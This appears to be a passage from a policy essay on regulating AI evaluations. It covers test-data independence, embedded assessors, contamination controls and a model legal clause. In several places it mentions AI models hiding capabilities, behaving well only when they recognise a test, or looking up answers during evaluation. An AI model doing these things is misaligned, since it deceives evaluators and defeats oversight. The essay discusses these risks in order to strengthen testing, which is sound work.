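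Kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same. If two coders each mark "absent" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of documents by chance, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0. This explains the zeros for two kinds of contamination control, which hardly any document mentioned. On a measure less sensitive to lopsided answers, agreement on elicitation was 0.63, just above the minimum of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance.

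An author who had not coded any documents then settled the disputes, so the 13% depends partly on one person's judgement. The team had also planned to recode nine pilot documents but lacked the time and money. The first capability score in a document is often not from a safety test, so developers may describe their dangerous-capability tests better or worse than the audit suggests. The audit is good evidence that full accounts of elicitation were uncommon, but not that the rate was 13% rather than 20%.

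### Assessors inside the company

An outside evaluator can find out what a report omits, but only with the company's cooperation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

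In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Embedded assessors could obtain evidence that an outside assessor with 20 days' access to a finished model could not. If their scope allowed it, they could read the log of test scores, count the versions the developer discarded and find out whether a published score was the best of 30. They could also ask the engineers which tasks had guided training. This would let them check whether the test had been kept separate from development choices, which an outsider would struggle to establish.

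The assessors' own independence is harder to judge. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The publication terms support that freedom, especially because Anthropic has no veto. But assessors who work inside a company rely on it for access, and those who want that access renewed have a reason to avoid conflict. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for a public authority with legal powers.

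The Code also limits how long a signatory can hold up publication of findings by outside evaluators who test a model after release. The signatory's disclosure procedure may not allow it to delay or block those findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is necessary for safety. OpenAI's right to request a delay fits within that limit if the assessor can refuse or the delay is short.

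METR works with both companies, so any weakness in its methods could affect the evidence about both companies' models.

### When an imperfect test should change a decision

A test can improve a decision even if it is often wrong. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. A test flags 70% of models that have the ability and 20% of models that don't. If it flags the new model, the chance that the model has the ability rises to

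(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.47,

or 47%. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to about 9%.

Whether the test result changes the developer's decision depends on what is at stake. Suppose extra safeguards cost €1 million and would prevent an expected loss of €4 million if the model has the ability. They are worth adding if the chance that it has the ability is above 25%. Without a test, the developer would leave them out because the chance is only 20%. If the test flagged the model, the developer would add them.

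If the loss would be €50 million, the safeguards are worth their cost at any chance above 2%. Both 47% and 9% are above that, so the developer should add them whatever the result. For a clean result to justify leaving them out, the test would have to catch about 94% of models with the ability, instead of 70%. A result from a weak test can therefore justify adding precautions, but it rarely justifies removing them when the possible harm is very large.

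Imperfect tests can also help with comparisons. If evaluators give two versions of a model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, many of the test's faults affect both scores equally, so the difference between the scores can still be informative. The comparison fails if the faults affect the versions unequally, for example because one had trained on similar tasks or was better at recognising when it is being tested.

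The calculation also needs an estimate of how often the test misses a dangerous ability, and independent test data don't provide one. Evaluators could estimate this by running the test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have the ability and hide it. The Code includes these "model organisms" among its evaluation methods. The estimate may be too low, though, because a model trained to hide an ability may be easier to detect than one that learned to hide it without anyone intending it.

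## How to write evaluation rules that can be revised

Lawmakers usually specify a test method as well as requiring providers to test their systems properly. This gives companies predictability and equal treatment, and it makes a breach easier to prove. Suppose a company's mole classifier scored well on photographs that were also used to train it. If the law requires separate test photographs, an inspector only has to compare two sets of files. Without that requirement, the inspector would need experts to argue that the test was inadequate, and the company would hire experts to argue the opposite.

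### Precise rules and open standards

Legal scholars call a precise requirement a rule and a broadly worded one a standard, which is different from the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC write. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A speed limit is set before anyone drives, while much of what a duty to drive safely requires is decided afterwards, when a court judges whether someone's driving was safe.

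*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) identifies three qualities that lawmakers want from a rule. It should be transparent, so that everyone understands its words in the same way; accessible, so that people can apply it without much effort; and congruent, so that it produces the results lawmakers want. Diver compared three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire, and each has a counterpart in AI testing.

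| Diver's rule for pilots | A counterpart for AI testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their 60th birthday | Hold back 20% of the data and test on it once | Fits some cases badly: healthy pilots must stop, and a test on the same patients' moles passes |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Test the system adequately | People disagree about what it requires |
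| Tables combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures | Tables set the tests for each type of model, use and training method | Hard to apply, and any entry can go out of date |

Making a rule more precise can stop officials from misapplying it, but its drafters may fail to foresee the cases it will cover. They can amend it, but Diver points out that amendment is costly and that the faulty rule does harm in the meantime.

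Precise rules generally cost more to write than open standards but less to apply. Suppose a precise testing rule costs €1 million to write and €1,000 per case to apply, while an open standard costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 per case, because each case needs experts. The rule saves €9,000 per case, so it recovers its extra €900,000 after 100 cases. At 30 cases a year, that takes three years and four months. If new training methods force lawmakers to rewrite the rule every 18 months, only 45 cases arise between rewrites, and the open standard is cheaper. Fon and Parisi model this trade-off in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* and relate the best level of detail to the volume of litigation and how quickly a law becomes obsolete.

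By this reasoning, rules for classifiers should be more precise than rules for frontier models. Companies sell many classifiers and build them in similar ways, so a precise rule will apply to many cases before it needs rewriting. There are few frontier models, and their developers change methods quickly. Diver also observes that lawmakers tend to word licensing criteria more openly than prohibitions, because a licence depends on a prediction about future conduct. Tests before release are also meant to predict how a system will behave.

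Diver's analysis may also help explain why the AI Act doesn't define "independent". Open wording becomes more attractive as more people must agree on a text and as their values differ more. Parliament and 27 governments could agree on the word more easily than on one of its four meanings. Caputo accepts that rules must be specific to mean anything, but warns that too much specificity can become a trap when the technology changes.

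Lawmakers can be more precise in some parts of a law than in others. A ban on choosing a model version by its final test score will make sense for as long as people use held-out tests, but a benchmark named in the law may be out of date before the law takes effect.

### Europe's driving cycle

Car manufacturers in Europe used to measure official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle. Regulators last amended the test in the 1990s. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2013) notes that it was not originally designed to measure fuel use or CO2. In 2009, the EU nevertheless used it to set mandatory limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars.

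*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official emissions figures with fuel data from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Over that period, the official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but the estimated real average fell by only 10%.

The gap grew mostly because manufacturers tuned cars to the test and used loopholes in its procedure. For example, they supplied favourable figures for a car's driving resistance, which the laboratory used to set the rollers, and they took advantage of permitted tolerances. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

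Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. The ICCT found much smaller gaps, which did not grow markedly, in tests that closely resembled the official one and used cars supplied by manufacturers. A developer that trains on 40 kinds of benchmark task creates the same difficulty, because new tasks of those kinds will also give an inflated score.

A more realistic test, WLTP, began to replace the old cycle in September 2017. On Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel use, the average gap was 37% for cars built in 2017. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, it was about 11% to 12%, according to Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*. The newer figure excludes plug-in hybrids, which emitted about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because owners drove on electricity far less than the test assumed.

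European lawmakers also added a check that doesn't depend on the laboratory. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the Commission must use the data to monitor whether official values remain representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The European Commission says national authorities must also test cars already on the road. Díaz and colleagues used meter data from about 8 million cars to put the gap at 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023, again excluding plug-in hybrids. They recommend lowering a manufacturer's future emission targets if its gap grows, so that tuning a car to the test would no longer make compliance cheaper.

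Car testing closely resembled AI evaluation. Carmakers knew the test in advance, had a strong reason to do well on it, and could prepare for it without improving ordinary performance as much. The counterpart to evaluation awareness was software that could detect a pollution test and change how the engine ran. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had this software.

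But a meter can measure a car's fuel use, whereas someone has to judge whether software gave a patient's referral the right priority. Benchmark answers can also get into a model's training data by accident through a web crawl, a problem that doesn't arise when a driving cycle stays public for years. Regulators used the old driving cycle for decades, while SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months.

### The US animal-testing requirement

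In 1962, the US Congress required drug companies to report "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before trying a new drug on people. In December 2022, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 replaced that phrase with "nonclinical tests". The new definition's examples include cell-based tests, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices containing living cells. Companies may still test on animals, but the statute now lists animal tests as one example among several.

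Here, as in the AI Act, lawmakers had written a method into a statute, so only the legislature could change it. They fixed this by stating the purpose of the evidence and listing the old method as one example among several, which is a useful model for AI rules. Even under the new wording, companies still have to show that each alternative works, for example that an organ chip predicts liver damage. The FDA didn't publish a plan to phase out animal tests for certain drugs until April 2025.

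The comparison with animal tests fails because the reasons for change differ. Critics of animal tests objected to the animals' suffering and to the tests' limited ability to predict effects in people, not to drugs being tailored to pass them. The methods that replace animal tests also still need separate test data. A company that replaces animals with a computer model of the liver has to check the model against drugs that its developers did not use to build it.

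### Devices for revision

The AI Act's authors expected the technology to change and included several ways to adapt. Their record so far is mixed.

| Device | How it adapts | Record for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in the law, details in harmonised standards | Standards bodies rewrite the details | Requested in May 2023; the first for high-risk AI reached the Official Journal in October 2026, with none yet on data or accuracy |
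| "State of the art" clause | The duty changes as expert practice changes | Applies to the evaluation of the largest models, but experts often disagree about good practice |
| Delegated act | The Commission changes specified parts of the law | The power to update the compute threshold is apparently still unused |
| Review date | The law tells the Commission when to reconsider | The 2024 text requires a yearly check of the high-risk list and a report on the whole Act by August 2029 |
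| Guidance | The authority issues a new version | Guidelines on general-purpose models came in July 2025; those on high-risk systems, due in February 2026, were still a draft in May |
| Regulatory sandbox | Authorities learn from supervised trials | The 2024 text gave each member state until August 2026 to have one, but there are few success stories |

Harmonised standards were already late in 2024, when the Joint Research Centre reported that committees were struggling to agree on what new ones should cover. The Centre wanted general standards to regulate how providers choose and justify their metrics. Such requirements should last longer than a list of metrics, though they are harder to enforce.

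A "state of the art" clause adapts fastest because it can change without a vote, but a provider may not know when a test has stopped being acceptable. In January 2026, reporting SWE-bench Verified scores was common practice. A month later, OpenAI published its reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Providers can't always look up the state of the art, since the Joint Research Centre noted in 2024 that existing international standards didn't address many modern systems, including generative AI. A fair authority would judge a test by what experts knew when the provider ran it, and would say how long the result remained usable.

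Review dates require someone to review a text, but they may come at the wrong time. The yearly check concerns which uses the law covers, so a review of what "independent evaluation" means could wait until the 2029 report. Guidance can change sooner, as the reopening of draft Annex 22 shows, but a provider can't be sure that a court will agree with it.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under an authority's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that Britain's financial regulator launched the first sandbox in 2016 and that the idea spread to more than 70 jurisdictions. They argue that one company's experience is too little to prompt a change in the law. National authorities and the AI Office have to collect results from many companies, which requires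 technical test environments that produce comparable evidence. Companies have hesitated to take part, partly because they fear they could still face penalties under other laws, such as medical device rules.

Sandboxes could show how AI systems' test scores compare with their performance in use, as fuel meters did for cars. If 50 companies recorded both, an authority could see which kinds of test predicted later performance. It could then revise its guidance when the gap between scores and performance grew, instead of waiting for a review date.

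### Substitutes for the independence clause

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen or replace a bare requirement for independent test data. The table compares four of them against the five types of contamination in Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy.

| Proposal | Direct (the item leaked) | Derivative (its source leaked) | Temporal (the outcome leaked) | Distributional (the pattern is familiar) | Acquired (found during the test) |
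|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written after the training cutoff | Closed until a model trains on the items | Open | Closed only if the answer was still unknown at the cutoff | Open | Open |
| Sets held by a third party | Closed while the set stays private | Open | Open | Open | Open unless the holder isolates and reviews each run |
| Altered versions of items | Partly closed, since exact recall no longer helps | Open | Open | Controlled if the tester reports both scores | Open |
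| Contamination-resistant release | Closed in theory | Open | Open | Open | Open |

New tests are a strong defence against leaks, but they make it harder to treat providers equally. If this year's items are harder than last year's, a pass mark of 80% is harder to reach. An authority could score the same reference model on both sets. If the model got 70% on the old items and 64% on the new ones, and hadn't been trained on either set, the authority would have a reason to lower the pass mark by about six points.

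A third party can keep a test set private and also serve as an independent evaluator. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that private sets make it harder for others to verify results. This matters for a legal test because many published coding tasks have turned out to be faulty. A provider that failed would need some way to challenge the test items, perhaps through a reviewer who could see them but had to keep them secret.

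Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rephrasing test items tends to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty. It is better to publish a procedure that generates new items. Angulo and colleagues argue that this reduces direct, temporal and distributional contamination together, although a developer could still train on the generator's output.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a language model processes a question, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses to write the answer. To start answering, it needs only these keys and values and one further set of numbers for the last token. Ordinary training also needs the question's words, because it compares the model's predictions with them. A benchmark's developers could therefore publish the numbers and withhold the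 words.

The numbers work only for the model that produced them, so they would be computed with a widely used "anchor" model, and testers would translate them for other models. A poor translation could lower a score and make a dangerous model look weak. Testers would also need access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of hosted models often lack. And a model that understands a question well enough to answer it might also repeat it in words if asked, which would defeat the purpose. The proposal is a call for research, and a law shouldn't rely on it yet.

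Disclosure closes none of the five routes, but it tells readers which ones remain open. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields for each published score:

- **Groups:** the score for each relevant group of items, with the number of items and a margin of error.
- **Elicitation:** the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them.
- **Contamination:** an entry for each of the five types, which may be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
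- **Regeneration:** whether the tester has published a way to produce new items.

The example record covers a test of an agent that works on clinical genomics. It lists direct contamination as controlled, because nobody had published the scored items with their answers, and derivative contamination as not controlled, because the items come from published case reports. Temporal contamination is unknown, because nobody outside the developers can verify the models' cutoff dates. Acquired contamination is listed as controlled, because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. But nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment, so under the form's rules this entry becomes "unknown".

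Someone who enters "unknown" should give a reason: nobody in their position could check, they could have checked but didn't, or they know and won't say. At present, the entry is usually missing altogether; in the audit of 38 documents, coders did not find 60% of the entries they looked for. The form relies on honest reporting, and its authors have not yet studied how well evaluators can complete it.

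Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of leaked test items, but it can require many checks. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than one case in 1,000, a hospital group would have to check 2,995 randomly chosen cases and find no serious errors. Doctors could review every recommendation while the group did this. But it would be irresponsible to use the same method to measure how often a model helps people make a virus.

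### The case for keeping the old clause

None of these proposals removes the need for separate test data. Evaluators who write new test items still have to keep them from developers, and a private test set is useful only while it stays private. Monitoring starts too late to help decide whether a product should go on sale.

Dropping the requirement would also reward leakage. Two companies might have systems that would each solve 60% of unfamiliar cases. If the first keeps the test items out of training and the second trains on them, the first might score 60% and the second 95%. With a pass mark of 80% and no separation rule, only the second would pass. An authority could object that the higher score was misleading, but it would have to prove this from the system's behaviour, which outside auditors still do poorly.

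The existing definition is also more useful than its critics sometimes acknowledge, particularly if authorities classify a benchmark used to guide development as validation data. For a mole classifier that runs on a hospital's own computer, separate, properly sampled data are still most of what a good test needs.

The best argument against the old clause is that it encourages overconfidence. A provider can truthfully say that its test data were independent, and a buyer may conclude that the score predicts performance in use. That is a reason to stop treating separation as sufficient, but not to drop the requirement. Similarly, when European lawmakers required fuel meters in cars, they kept a laboratory test because controlled conditions make results comparable.

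### A model clause

The following clause combines a precise rule on separation with a more open duty to deal with whatever separation leaves unresolved.

> 1. A provider shall support each claim about a system's performance or behaviour with a test on cases that nobody used to train, develop or select the tested version.
> 2. With each result, the provider shall state which version and use the result covers. The provider shall also list every known way the system could have achieved the result without the claimed ability or behaviour, and state whether each way was closed, open or unknown, and why.
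> 3. If a way was open or unknown, the provider shall narrow the claim or add other evidence, in proportion to the possible harm. If the provider or its supplier could have checked a way but did not, that way counts as open.
> 4. The authority shall publish accepted methods and revise them at least once a year, using evidence from systems in use. A provider may use another method if it shows that the method serves the same purpose.

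Paragraph 1 refers to cases, so a new customer's message to a help desk counts as new even if the same words appear in the training data. Paragraph 3 attaches consequences to "unknown" because a provider would otherwise have little reason to search its training data.

Compliance is straightforward for a company that makes a mole classifier, and the extra work is mainly keeping a log. The company photographs 1,000 new patients at clinics that supplied no training data, fixes one version of the classifier and tests it once. It measures an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of 4.3 points. Patient records show that nobody appears in both the training and test data, and the classifier has no network connection, so it cannot look up answers. The company limits its claim to the kinds of patient and camera in the test. If it had tested 30 versions on these photographs and kept the best, it would have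 broken paragraph 1, but whether it would have broken the AI Act is arguable.

A frontier coding agent is a harder case. Its developer claims that it completes 80% of programming tasks and never changes files without permission. Programmers write 500 new tasks after the agent's training data ends, and the agent solves 80% of them, with a margin of 6.1 points. It solves 66% of altered versions of the same tasks. The developer has isolated the test and checked the transcripts and network records, so it can mark as closed the possibility that the agent looked up answers. It could have searched the training data for the tasks' sources but didn't, so the possibility that the training data contained them counts as open.

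Under paragraph 3, the developer could search the data, report both scores and state that the 80% applies only to tasks like those in the test. The claim about permission also needs evidence from use, because the developer can't rule out that the agent behaved well only when it recognised a test. This evidence could come from a trial in which people approve every change before it takes effect. Such a trial is acceptable for code, but if the claim were that the model could not help anyone make a virus, the developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as attempts by experts to train the ability into the model. If doubt remained, the developer would have to withdraw the claim and plan its safeguards as if the model had the ability.

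The phrase "in proportion to the possible harm" has the same weakness as Diver's "unreasonable risk", because two authorities may demand different amounts of evidence for the same product. The published methods in paragraph 4 should reduce that difference as cases accumulate. Paragraph 3 could also be hard on small companies, because a supplier's refusal to check its training data would count against the firm that built on its model. The recruitment firm could fill part of the gap by testing on applications written after the model's cutoff date. To address the rest, it would have to pay for more testing, claim less or find a supplier willing to check.
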